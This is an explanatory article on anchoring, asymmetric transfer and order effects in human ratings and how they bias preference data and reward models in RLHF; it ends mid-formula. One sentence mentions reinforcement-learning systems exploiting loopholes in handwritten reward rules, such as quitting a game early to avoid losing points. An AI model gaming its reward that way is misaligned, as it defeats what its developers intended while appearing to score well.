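# Anchoring and Asymmetric Transfer in Subjective Ratings, and What They Mean for Learning Preferences from People

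## What anchoring and asymmetric transfer are

Suppose a woman tries two versions of a voice assistant and rates each on a scale from 1 to 7. She tries version A first and gives it a 3, then tries version B and gives it a 6. If she had started with B, she would still have given it a 6, but she would have given A a 4. The versions and her needs are the same in both cases, so the one-point difference in A's rating comes from the order alone.

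That extra point is an example of anchoring, in which an earlier number, item or answer (the anchor) influences a later judgement, usually by pulling it towards the anchor. The example also shows asymmetric transfer, because rating B first changes her rating of A, but rating A first doesn't change her rating of B. Asymmetric transfer matters because the usual remedy for order effects is to have half the raters start with each item, then average the ratings. Here that gives averages of 3.5 for A and 6 for B, a gap of 2.5 points, whereas the gap is 3 points when each item's rating is taken from the order in which it comes first.

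Cockburn and Gutwin (2019) joined the two terms in *Anchoring Effects and Troublesome Asymmetric Transfer in Subjective Ratings*, a paper for researchers in human–computer interaction, who routinely ask people to try several designs and rate each. People who train AI systems on human judgements do much the same on a larger scale, and use the ratings to shape what the system does.

### The item, the impression and the number

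A rater uses an item, here an assistant with a certain speed and error rate, forms an impression of it, and picks a number to report that impression. The researcher sees only the number, but usually wants to know how good the item is to the rater, apart from whatever number she gives it. This is the item's underlying value, written u.

The order in which people rate items can change their impressions of them. After a very slow assistant, an average one may really feel quick. Order can also change how a rater turns impressions into numbers, even when the impressions themselves stay the same. This is called a scale shift. Suppose a teacher gives the first essay 9 out of 10 and then reads one that is far better. She has only one point left to show the difference. If a later essay is as good as the first, she may well give it a 7, because she now uses 7 for the quality she used to mark as 9.

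Survey researchers divide the process more finely. In the prevailing account, which Gehlbach and Barge summarise in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses* (2012), a respondent has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement, and select an answer. A scale shift happens in the last step. An earlier item can also affect what the respondent remembers, which changes the judgement itself. The recorded rating doesn't show whether the judgement changed or only the use of the scale.

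*Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) argues against treating the rating an item gets when it comes first as the correct one. Being rated alone is still a context, and the right context depends on where the results will apply. If most future users of assistant A will have just switched from B, the 4 is arguably more useful than the 3, provided it reflects what they think of A and not a scale shift.

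### Carry-over and its directions

Carry-over, the broadest term, means any effect of an earlier item or condition on the response to a later one. Greenwald's example is a study of several drugs in which traces of the previous injection may still be in the body when the next reaction-time test begins. Gehlbach and Barge mention carry-over between questions in a survey, where people's views on expelling students for plagiarism depended on whether they had first considered firing a professor for the same offence.

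In assimilation, the later rating moves towards the earlier item or answer, as when the 6 for B lifts A from 3 to 4. In contrast, it moves away. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Carryover Effects and Counterbalancing* (2015) has a courtroom example: people might judge an average-looking defendant more harshly just after an attractive one than just after an unattractive one. Anchoring and assimilation overlap, but "anchoring" points to the cause, an identifiable earlier number or item, and "assimilation" to the direction in which the rating moved. (Why an anchor pulls at all is something psychologists still dispute.)

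Carry-over between two tasks can be symmetric, meaning that each affects the other about equally. The statistics tutorial *The Problem of Carryover Effects (2 of 2)* gives the example of people who both read out a list of colour names and name a series of colours. Practice may speed up whichever task comes second, or boredom may slow it down, but probably by a similar amount for both. This is a within-subjects design, meaning that each person does or judges everything under comparison. Researchers normally counterbalance such a design by giving different people different orders, so that each condition appears equally often in each position. Counterbalancing works for symmetric carry-over because coming second helps or harms both conditions about equally.

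Asymmetric transfer is carry-over from A to B that differs from carry-over from B to A. For example, someone who has just said how happy her marriage is may well let that answer influence what she says about her life as a whole, while answering the general question first may have little effect on her answer about her marriage. In 1976, Greenwald regarded counterbalancing as only a partial solution to carry-over, since the interference may not occur in both directions.

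### Anchors from outside and anchors of one's own

The best-known anchors come from outside the rater. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw 10 typically guessed 25%, while those who saw 65 typically guessed 45%. A few later studies that used visibly random numbers, such as die rolls, found no such effect, so the wheel result may not always hold.

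Rating tasks often contain outside numbers, such as a slider's starting position, the average score so far, or the mark on a worked example. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes an experiment in which people rated chatbot output for qualities such as readability and coherence. In the anchoring conditions, they saw the number 100 together with a reference text. The researchers expected this anchor to draw ratings towards 100 and make them more consistent. People who collect ratings tend to take agreement as a sign of quality, but a shared anchor could produce agreement by itself.

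A rater's own previous answer is harder to remove than a number on the screen, because anyone who rates two things has already answered once before reaching the second. Gehlbach and Barge tested whether that answer acts as an anchor. They gave a 50-item questionnaire with five-point scales to 103 trainee teachers and 69 of the teachers working with them, and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. One version put pairs of similar items next to each other, and the other put different items between them. The average gap between a person's answers to paired items was 0.63 scale points when the items were adjacent and 0.75 when they were separated. The gap was smaller for adjacent items in 18 of the 20 pairs. A second experiment, with 506 university alumni and a six-point scale, found average gaps of 0.77 for adjacent items and 0.92 for separated ones.

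These effects are small, a little over a tenth of a scale point, but they appeared with ordinary questions that nobody had written to mislead. They show that answers are more alike when the items are placed together, but not whether those answers are closer to u than when the items are apart. That depends on why the pull occurs.

In a 2026 online experiment, Li had 96 people do easy and hard memory tasks and rate the workload. Li compared the usual way of asking with one that kept the previous answer on display. The display made rating feel easier, and the reported difference between easy and hard tasks shrank slightly, which fits mild anchoring. Many participants also reported that they rated by comparison or tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers. So some of the influence of earlier answers seems to come from a strategy that raters know they are using.

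### How a system learns from judgements

A distorted rating in a product test misleads whoever reads the results, but it can do more damage when a machine learns from it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and adjusts it to maximise a reward. Someone has to supply the rule that assigns this reward, called the reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which it is far from obvious what should earn points. When engineers write down a rule, systems often find loopholes, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points.

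Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses human judgements instead of a handwritten rule. The feedback can be a score for a single item, a ranking, a correction, or a pairwise comparison, in which a person judges which of two items is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. In this last stage the reward model replaces the human raters and scores answers that none of them saw.

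To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their underlying values:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If the items are equally good, the difference is 0 and the chance that the rater prefers A is one half. If A is better by one unit, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. If A is better by two units, the chance is 88%. Fitting a reward model reverses the calculation. If people choose A in 73% of comparisons with B, the fitted uA exceeds uB by about 1. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every u would not change the probabilities.

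*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference by a factor, β, that describes how reliably people pick the better item. When β is 1, the formula is the same as the one above. When β is 0.5, people pick A only 62% of the time if it leads by one unit, and when β is 0, they pick each item 50% of the time.

### The assumption that order effects break

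The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the values of the two items being compared. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally assumes that a single reward function determines the probability of each choice for every prompt and every pair of answers. Under this assumption, a judgement depends only on the items in front of the rater and on random error, not on what she saw a minute ago or the number she gave it. The paper lists other ways in which real people depart from the assumption. Their preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators can want different things. Order effects are a further departure, and a rather awkward one, because they can arise with a single person and only two items.

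β can't account for order effects. Horter and colleagues point out that developers typically treat β as a fixed number, which amounts to assuming that people deviate from their real preferences through uniform random noise and not through systematic bias. Such noise only pushes choices towards fifty-fifty, so the better item still wins more than half the time as long as β is above zero. An order effect, however, can make people choose the worse item more than half the time. If A is better by half a unit, but whatever came before adds a whole unit to B, people will choose B 62% of the time, and a model fitted to their choices will rank B above A.

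A more radical worry is that there may not always be a u to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on constructed preferences, according to which people don't have a complete ranking of everything and may form a preference only when asked. According to the paper, this doesn't necessarily rule out learning from their choices. An annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But the data can look the same when annotators have no preference at all, or when their choices vary systematically with features the model should not learn, such as surface wording or presentation order.

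Random error and the effects of context are hard to tell apart, even with repeat judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random error could account for all of the disagreement. Someone who picks A with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time (ignoring the option of calling the answers about equal). But raters whose judgements had no random error could produce the same figure if the context changed between the two sessions. The distinction matters because collecting more judgements reliably helps only with random error.

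### Why more ratings do not remove a systematic error

We can write each rating of an item as u + b + e, where u is the value the researcher wants to measure, b is a shift that order produces in every rating (for example, because all the raters saw a strong item just before this one), and e is random error that averages zero. The average of n ratings is then u + b plus the average of the random errors, whose typical size shrinks with the square root of n. If single ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 4 ratings scatters by 0.5, the average of 100 by 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. A shift of 0.3 stays at 0.3 however many ratings are averaged. It is smaller than the random scatter with 4 ratings, but with 10,000 the average is a very precise estimate of u + b, and its confidence interval excludes u.

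The same thing happens with comparisons. Suppose A is better than B by one unit, but something earlier in the session always makes A seem half a unit better than it is. People then choose A 82% of the time instead of 73%, and as developers collect more comparisons, the fitted difference converges to 1.5 instead of the true 1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe when such errors average out. Their hypothesis, which they offer for testing, is about raters whose judgement may shift under stressful working conditions, but the same statistics apply here. If the shifts are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference, they act like additional noise, which averaging reduces. Shifts that persistently lean one way can survive averaging even when each rater shifts independently of the others. Correlation between raters also reduces the effective number of independent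 observations, so a thousand labels may hold the information of far fewer.

Shuffling the items separately for each rater deals with part of this, because the order no longer pushes all raters the same way on the same item. If carry-over is symmetric, shuffling also removes it from the average difference between A and B, since both items gain or lose equally from coming second. If transfer is asymmetric, some of it remains in that difference. In the voice assistant example, A gains a point from following B and B gains nothing from following A, so A's average stays at 3.5 however many people like that first rater take part.

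Someone who receives the data later may be unable to check for this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps but usually not a record of what each rater had seen before.

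## Why earlier items change later ratings

A guest rating hotel rooms out of 10 gives the first one a 3. The next room is much better, and she would have given it a 7 if she had seen it on its own, but she gives it a 6. Psychologists have four main explanations for this kind of pull toward an earlier rating, and any of them could account for the 6.

She may have started from the 3 and moved up until she reached a number that seemed acceptable, which left her at the low end of what she would accept. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this explanation, insufficient adjustment, in 1974. Or she may have wondered whether the second room was any better than the first, looked for similarities, noticed the thin curtains and the noise from the lift, and come to think less of the room. Psychologists call this selective accessibility, because information that fits the anchor comes to mind more easily than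 information that doesn't. Or her opinion of the room may be unaffected, but after a 3, a 7 feels like a bigger number than usual, so a 6 is enough to express it. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed this in 2012 and called it scale distortion. Or she may have rated the room by comparison with the last one instead of on a fixed scale, and given it a 6 because it was a good deal better than a room that got a 3.

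Each explanation predicts the same rating, so researchers have to change the conditions and see how the anchor's effect changes. If people adjust step by step from the anchor, hurrying them should leave their ratings closer to it. If the anchor has changed what they recall about an object, the effect should outlast a few unrelated questions and show up in other judgements of the same object, even in a different unit. If the anchor has distorted their sense of the scale, the distortion should disappear or change as soon as they think about another number on that scale. If people compare each item with the last one, telling them the right answer for the last one should change their next judgement.

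### Adjusting too little

Time pressure had no detectable effect on anchoring across four studies with 898 people, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025). All four analyses were fixed in advance. The correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or twice the true length. The rivers were about equally long in both conditions, but the estimates were 1,567 km higher after the high hints. Some participants had a time limit, which cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates were 1,629 km higher after high hints than after low ones with the limit, and 1,507 km higher without it, a difference well within the range of chance. In another study, 368 people answered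 quiz questions such as how fast a house cat can run. A seven-second limit more than halved the average response time and again made no detectable difference to anchoring.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment model. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that people move steadily away from the anchor and that a deadline can interrupt them. The results are weaker evidence against adjustment in general, because hurried people might take the same steps faster, and because people may move back and forth before they settle. Röseler and colleagues favour revising the model to include this back-and-forth movement.

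In the other two studies, the usual anchoring effect disappeared when the researchers changed how people answered. Sixty people, out of a planned 100, chose between two possible answers and showed no clear effect of the anchor. When 290 people marked the distance between two cities by clicking on a line, their answers moved away from the anchor: raising it by 100 km lowered the estimate by about 56 km. This may be because the hint also told people whether the true distance was above or below the anchor, and someone with little idea of the answer could have clicked near the middle of the remaining part of the line.

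In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes to study the process of estimating as well as the final estimate. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, which widens the pupils and reduces blinking, whereas a search guided by an anchor should involve quick, wide eye movements. In their first experiment, with 97 students, anchors led to larger and more frequent eye movements and less time spent on the relevant parts of the screen. Signs of effort appeared only when people estimated product prices, and even then the pupil widening was marginal (p = 0.086). In a second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at different distances from the truth. When the anchor was further away, they adjusted more, took longer, blinked less and had wider pupils.

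The researchers conclude that both processes occur, which is plausible, but other explanations fit the same measurements. People in the anchor condition had already answered one question about the item before they gave an estimate, which could have shortened their search. An anchor that is far too high or low might also surprise people and make them think harder, whether or not they adjust from it. The study doesn't contradict the time-pressure results, since adjusting could take effort even if a deadline doesn't cut it short.

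### Recalling what fits the anchor, or distorting the scale

Most anchoring experiments begin with a comparison, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, and then ask for an estimate. According to the selective accessibility theory, people answer by considering whether the tower could be 800 metres tall, and any supporting evidence they recall stays in mind. According to the scale distortion theory, 800 makes smaller numbers seem even smaller, so people need a higher number to express the height they have in mind.

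Frederick and Mochon separated the effect of the earlier item from the effect of its unit by changing the unit. People who first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates for a giraffe, also in pounds, than people who had estimated nothing first. Estimating the whale's weight in tons didn't change estimates for the giraffe. Both groups had thought about a whale, so using the same unit for both animals seems to have mattered more than thinking about a huge animal first.

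Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, repeated the experiment with an elephant and also asked some participants whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. They analysed answers from 835 people.

| What people did first | Average estimate for the giraffe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,131 lb |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 lb |
| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 lb |
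| Estimated the elephant in pounds, then compared the animals | 1,593 lb |
| Estimated the elephant in tons, then compared the animals | 1,588 lb |

The result matches Frederick and Mochon's without the comparison, but with it, the anchor in tons worked as well as the anchor in pounds. People could have converted tons to pounds in their heads, so the next experiment used two different quantities, weight and height. People who had estimated a wolf's weight, and then said whether a giraffe weighs more, put the giraffe's height at 16.5 feet on average, compared with 19.8 feet for people who estimated the height without those questions. A smaller mental picture of the giraffe would explain the difference, but it is hard to see how a distorted scale of pounds could. In a follow-up with random weights, a low weight reduced the height estimates from 17.1 feet to 15.3, but a high weight did not raise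 them.

Harris and Speekenbrink also found anchoring without a comparison question, and the effect was weaker but still present when the anchor and the answer were in different units. People imagined paying a credit card bill of $1,937. Among those who chose to pay only part of it, the median payment was $200 if the bill gave no minimum, $150 if it gave a minimum of 2%, and $94 if it gave the same minimum as $38.74.

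These results favour selective accessibility, at least when people compare the two objects. Yet Röseler and colleagues describe the theory as falsified, citing 2019 work by Harris and others and a 2021 preprint by Štěpán Bahník. The preprint reports that anchoring does not bring to mind examples associated with the anchor's value. If so, the theory is wrong about its central step. But in another 2021 paper, Bahník reports a result that selective accessibility explains more easily than scale distortion does.

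In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people compare the sizes of 13 objects with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, while the number people had considered immediately before had little or no effect. Later questions would have overwritten any distortion of the scale many times by then, so people must have kept something about each object in memory. This could have been the information they had recalled, the anchor itself, or a rough estimate they had made during the comparison.

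When someone rates a series of items, her anchor is her own last answer. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Variations on anchoring* with 388 people and 22 scales, one of which they later dropped. On the weight scale, for example, people estimated the weight of a fox or an elephant and then of a donkey. Averaged over the scales, estimates of the second item were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after a high first item than after a low one. Just asking whether a fox weighs more than a donkey, with no number involved, had no detectable effect. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this, since people would presumably look for similarities between the animals in that case too.

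The effect disappeared when people first estimated how much the fox and the elephant weigh and pictured both weights on a scale. This is what we would expect if the effect comes from the scale shifting, because two fixed points would hold it in place. The effects of the light and heavy animals might instead have cancelled out, but then the exercise should also have changed people's estimates for the fox and the elephant, and Bahník and colleagues found no sign of that.

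Scale distortion is the better-supported explanation for ratings given one after another on the same scale. When people explicitly compare an item with an anchor, their impression of the item itself also seems to change. No single explanation covers all the experiments, and most of these researchers expect that more than one process is involved.

### The range and the ranks

So far, the influence has come from one earlier item or number. Raters usually see many items, and the whole set affects how they judge each one. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this in the 1960s in his range–frequency theory, which starts from two habits that people have when they use a scale. They tend to give each point on the scale an equal share of the range between the worst item and the best. They also tend to use each point about equally often. If the items are evenly spread, the two habits lead to the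 same ratings. If most of the items are bunched at one end, the habits conflict, and people compromise:

judgement = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

Both positions run from 0 to 1. The range position is the item's distance from the lowest item, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest items. The rank position is the share of the other items that are lower. The weight w is also between 0 and 1, and estimates from experiments are usually about 0.5.

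For example, an item worth 50 might appear in two five-item sets, each with values ranging from 10 to 90. Its range position is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5 in both sets, but it is worth more than three of the other items in the first set and only one in the second.

| Items in the set | Range position of 50 | Rank position of 50 | Judgement (w = 0.5) | Rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
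| 10, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

The last column is 1 plus six times the judgement. The same item is rated 1.5 points lower because the other items in its set are better, which is a contrast effect. The items worth 10 and 90 get a 1 and a 7 in both sets because they are the worst and the best in each. The average rating of the whole set still rises, from about 3.6 in the poorer set to 4.4 in the better one.

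As a rater works through a sequence, the set of items she compares against grows, and this can produce asymmetric transfer. Suppose a rater has seen items worth 10, 20 and 30 and judges each new item only against those she has seen. If 50 comes next, it is the best so far and gets a 7. If 90 comes before it, the 50 gets 4.75, a drop of 2.25 points. The transfer is asymmetric because the 90 gets a 7 in either order. Real raters also have some idea from outside the session of what is normal, so the drop would be smaller.

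Telling people about the effect may not prevent it. In a 1968 study cited in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009), Parducci found that people's judgements of how bad a moral offence was depended on the other offences in the set, even when he told them to ignore the others.

### Assimilation and contrast in one sequence

According to range–frequency theory, a good item makes later ones look worse. In the fox and donkey experiment, a high number made the next number higher. Both effects can occur at once because an earlier item leaves both an impression and a number. Matthews and Stewart separated the two effects by having people estimate the prices of items with known prices.

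In one of their experiments, 28 people saw 110 pictures of women's shoes and boots, with real prices from £6 to £140, each in a different random order. For each person, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted her estimate from the item's real price, the previous item's real price, and the estimate she had given for the previous item. Averaged over the participants, it came to:

estimate = 12.9 + 0.43 × price − 0.05 × previous price + 0.16 × previous estimate

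Suppose two people have just seen the same pair of boots, and the first guessed that they cost £50 and the second £70. The equation predicts that the second person's next estimate will be about £3.20 higher than the first person's, which is assimilation to the previous answer. Now suppose both guessed £50, but the second person saw boots that actually cost £20 more. Her next estimate should be about £1 lower than the first person's, which is contrast with the previous item. An earlier experiment, in which 25 people priced 100 Ikea chairs, gave the same pattern.

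Comparison with the last item explains why a higher previous answer raises the next answer, while a previous item that looks more expensive lowers it. If a person says £70 for a pair of boots and the next pair looks £10 cheaper, she says £60. If she had said £80 for the first pair, she would say £70 for the second. But if the first pair had looked more expensive and she had still said £70, the second would have seemed more than £10 cheaper, and she would have said less than £60.

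The two influences nearly cancel. When an item costs £10 more, people's estimate for it rises by about £4.30, which raises their next estimate by about 70p. Contrast with the earlier item lowers that next estimate by about 49p, for a net increase of 21p. An analyst who looked only at the previous item and ignored people's answers to it could easily conclude that order made no difference.

The researchers then repeated the shoe experiment with 28 new people, who saw the real price after each answer. The previous estimate no longer had a significant effect, and a higher previous price pushed the next estimate up instead of down. This makes sense if people had been comparing each item with the last one all along and now started from its real price. If they had only been repeating similar numbers out of habit, seeing the real price should have made little difference. Seeing real prices made people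 more accurate, but the previous item and answer together still accounted for about the same share of the variation, a little under 4% in both experiments. The item two places back had no reliable effect in any of the experiments.

The contrast here is weak. In the first shoe experiment, it fell just short of significance when the researchers controlled for gradual drift over the session (p = 0.066), while the assimilation remained clear. Still, Matthews and Stewart point out that this combination of assimilation and contrast is common in experiments on loudness and brightness.

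As a rule of thumb, a person's ratings assimilate to the last number she gave or saw, especially when she is unsure of her answer, and contrast with the earlier items, especially when those set a new standard for good or bad. The distance between items is a less reliable guide. Selective accessibility theorists have predicted contrast when an anchor is extreme, but Röseler and colleagues cite more recent work suggesting that judgements move away from nearby values and toward distant ones. After our hotel guest rates a luxurious room 9, that number pulls her next rating up while the room's high standard pulls it down, and these theories don't predict which effect will be stronger.

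### Facts and preferences

The questions about rivers, giraffes and boots all have correct answers that most people don't know. A person who says how much she likes something isn't guessing at a fact, and she may have more to go on besides the anchor. Familiarity seems to reduce anchoring even on factual questions. Of the 21 items in the first eye-tracking experiment, only the price of toilet paper was not significantly affected by the anchors.

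Anchoring of factual estimates is one of psychology's more dependable findings. A replication project with 36 samples found stronger effects than the original study had. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a more mixed record for preferences. In the best-known experiment, published in 2003, Dan Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then the most they would pay. Some of the purchases could go ahead, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered more. A Swedish team found an effect for five of six products in 2010, with 116 students, but Fudenberg and colleagues found none for any of their six in 2012, with 78 students.

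The failed replication used computer-generated random numbers instead of Social Security digits, and recruited people for a laboratory session instead of running the task in class. Yoon and colleagues varied both in new experiments, and neither explained the disagreement. Their own studies, with 392 students in all, showed strong effects, near the middle of the range that earlier researchers had reported. When they pooled the data, they found no sign that selective publication had created the effect. The degree of overlap between the anchors and the prices people were willing to pay did make a difference.

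Not every later test has found an anchoring effect. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, and then asked for the lowest price they would accept. In a large sample, the random price had no effect on that lowest price. On balance, anchors seem to move what people say they would pay, but less reliably than they move estimates of river lengths.

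In *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023), 246 people rated the quality of a product twelve times by moving a slider on a screen that showed no numbers. Each time, they saw an interval that contained the true quality, and they were paid more the closer their rating came to it, so the best choice was always the middle of the interval. Some people saw a suggested rating at the top of the scale, some saw one at the bottom, and some saw their group's average rating from the previous round, which carried no information about the current round.

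Compared with people who saw no suggestion, those who saw the high one rated the product higher by about 3% of the interval's width, and those who saw the group average by about 4%. The low suggestion had no significant effect. The group average mattered mainly when it was too high, and in those rounds it raised ratings by about 11% of the interval's width. Participants also trusted the group average more than the fixed suggestions. These shifts were small, but they occurred even though people lost money by them. Because the shifts went only upwards, high and low suggestions would not cancel out in an average. The experiment is limited as evidence about preferences because participants were estimating a hidden quality with a correct value, not saying what they liked.

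### A shifted scale or a changed impression

Suppose an earlier room leads the hotel guest to give room A a 6 when she would normally give it a 7, and on another day she gives room B her normal rating of 6. A system that learns from her ratings will treat A and B as equally good. If the earlier room changed only how she used the scale, the system is wrong, because she would still choose A over B. In principle, someone who knew how her use of the scale had shifted could recover that preference. If the earlier room really made her think less of A, the system is right about her opinion at that moment, and she might have no preference between the two. In that case, correcting the numbers can't settle which opinion the system should learn, because that depends, as Greenwald argued, on where the results will apply.

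The theories disagree about whether earlier items change a person's impression of an item or only the rating they give it. The impression stays the same under scale distortion but changes under selective accessibility. Range–frequency theory could describe either, since its formula only connects a set of items to a judgement, but Parducci took the judgement to be something people feel and used the theory to explain happiness. Insufficient adjustment and comparison with the last item mainly explain how people arrive at a number, and don't require the item to seem better or worse.

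Asking for the judgement in another form helps distinguish a shifted scale from a changed impression. If the effect disappears when the unit changes, as it did when people estimated the elephant's weight in tons, the anchor has probably affected the scale. If the effect spreads from a wolf's weight to a giraffe's height, the impression has probably changed. Another test is to give people fixed reference points, which should steady a scale but have no obvious way of restoring a changed impression.

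How long an effect lasts is also evidence of its cause, though weaker evidence. Yoon and Fong (2019) found in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* that a random anchor's influence on what people would pay faded over time but didn't disappear completely, and Bahník gives the period as eight weeks. A momentary distortion of the scale could hardly last that long. People may have come to value the products differently, or they may have remembered roughly what they first said and repeated it.

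The most direct test is whether people's choices change along with their numbers. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007), doctors judged the chance that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after considering an irrelevant number. Their estimates averaged 23% after a low number and 53% after a high one, but the treatments they chose did not differ. The irrelevant number seems to have changed the doctors' estimates without changing their real opinion of the patient. This isn't proof, because a 23% chance of a clot may already be enough to justify treatment, in which case a doctor who really believed 53% would make the same choice. To rule that out, the options have to be close enough that a real change of opinion would change the choice.

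## Choosing what to ask people: ratings or comparisons

The irrelevant number raised the doctors' estimates but didn't change the treatments they chose, which suggests that asking people for choices may be safer than asking for numbers. A good argument supports this, but it applies to only some order effects, and a choice usually gives less information than a rating.

A developer who wants to know which of a chatbot's answers people like could ask raters to score one answer at a time, or to score several on the same screen. She could also ask them which of two answers is better, or have them rank four. Another option is to ask them to score an answer while showing them a reference answer and its score.

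We can compare these questions by counting the possible replies. If a question has n equally likely replies, each reply carries log₂ n bits of information, so a choice between two items carries one bit and a rating on a five-point scale carries about 2.3. These are upper limits, and a rater who gives nearly every item a 4 conveys much less.

| Question | Most information per reply | Order effects that remain |
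|---|---|---|
| Rate one item from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits | Drift in how the rater uses the scale, pull toward her last answer, contrast with earlier items |
| Rate four items on one screen from 1 to 5 | 9.3 bits | Position on the screen, influence of the other three items; drift affects all four alike |
| Choose the better of two items | 1 bit | Position, influence of the item read first, criteria carried over from earlier pairs |
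| Rank four items | 4.6 bits | The same as for a choice between two, spread over a longer list |
| Rate one item from 1 to 5 beside a reference | 2.3 bits | Pull toward the reference, and probably less drift |

A comparison can provide more than one bit of information if people also say how much better the winner is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". But they changed their "slightly better" judgements so often when they repeated the task that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. In that study, the finer options added less usable information than the number of options would suggest.

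### Why drift cancels in a comparison

Suppose that a rater's score for an item is

rating = a + b·u + e

where u is the item's underlying value and e is random error. The term a is the general level of her scores, and b is the number of points she gives for each extra unit of value. After a run of excellent answers she may become stricter, so that a falls. Say b is 1, and a drops from 0 in the morning to −2 in the afternoon. Leaving random error aside, she gives a 4 to an answer worth 4 in the morning, and a 3 to an answer worth 5 in the afternoon. Her ratings put the two answers in the wrong order.

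If she judges both answers at the same time, the same a applies to both, and the difference between her ratings is

(a + b·u1 + e1) − (a + b·u2 + e2) = b(u1 − u2) + (e1 − e2)

The drift has cancelled, so the better answer leads by a point whether she would rate the two 5 and 4 in the morning or 3 and 2 in the afternoon. A pairwise comparison records only the sign of this difference, so a change in a can't affect the result. A change in b can't turn a positive difference negative, although a smaller b makes random error more likely to do so, just as a smaller β does in the Bradley–Terry formula.

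Ratings of several items on one screen have the same advantage, as long as the developer uses only the differences within each screen. Averaging scores across screens would reintroduce the drift. A comparison also avoids the problem of the teacher who has only one point left for a much better essay, because the teacher can always answer "the second one is better."

A scale shift cancels here, but if earlier items have changed the rater's impressions, that change cancels only when it raises or lowers the impressions of both items by the same amount.

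### What does not cancel

If people favor one position on the screen, the difference gains a constant, p, and becomes b(u1 − u2) + p. In a survey experiment on AI regulation, for instance, people chose the first-listed of two proposals 55.8% of the time, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The item a person reads first can also change how she judges the other one. In the simplest case, her impression of the second item moves a fraction k of the way toward her impression of the first, and the difference between them shrinks from u1 − u2 to (1 − k)(u1 − u2). She will still tend to choose the better item, but random errors will more often lead her to choose the worse one.

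Experiments on perception suggest that comparisons can be biased too. Psychologists often ask people which of two tones is louder or which of two flashes lasts longer. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* describes a series of studies that found several kinds of bias in such answers, although the classical theory treats them as independent of a person's internal standards, provided she doesn't favour one position. One likely reason for the bias is that people have to hold the first item in memory. *Prior and Present Evidence* studied vibrations on the skin averaging 34 Hz and proposed that the memory of the first vibration drifts toward that average. On this account, 40 Hz and 44 Hz are easier to tell apart when a person feels the 40 first, because her memory of it drifts away from 44, than when she feels the 44 first and her memory of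 it drifts toward 40.

Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, use a model in which people mix each item with a reference level, roughly what they have come to expect, and may give the two items different weights. If both items have the same reference level r, the perceived difference is

s1(u1 − r) − s2(u2 − r)

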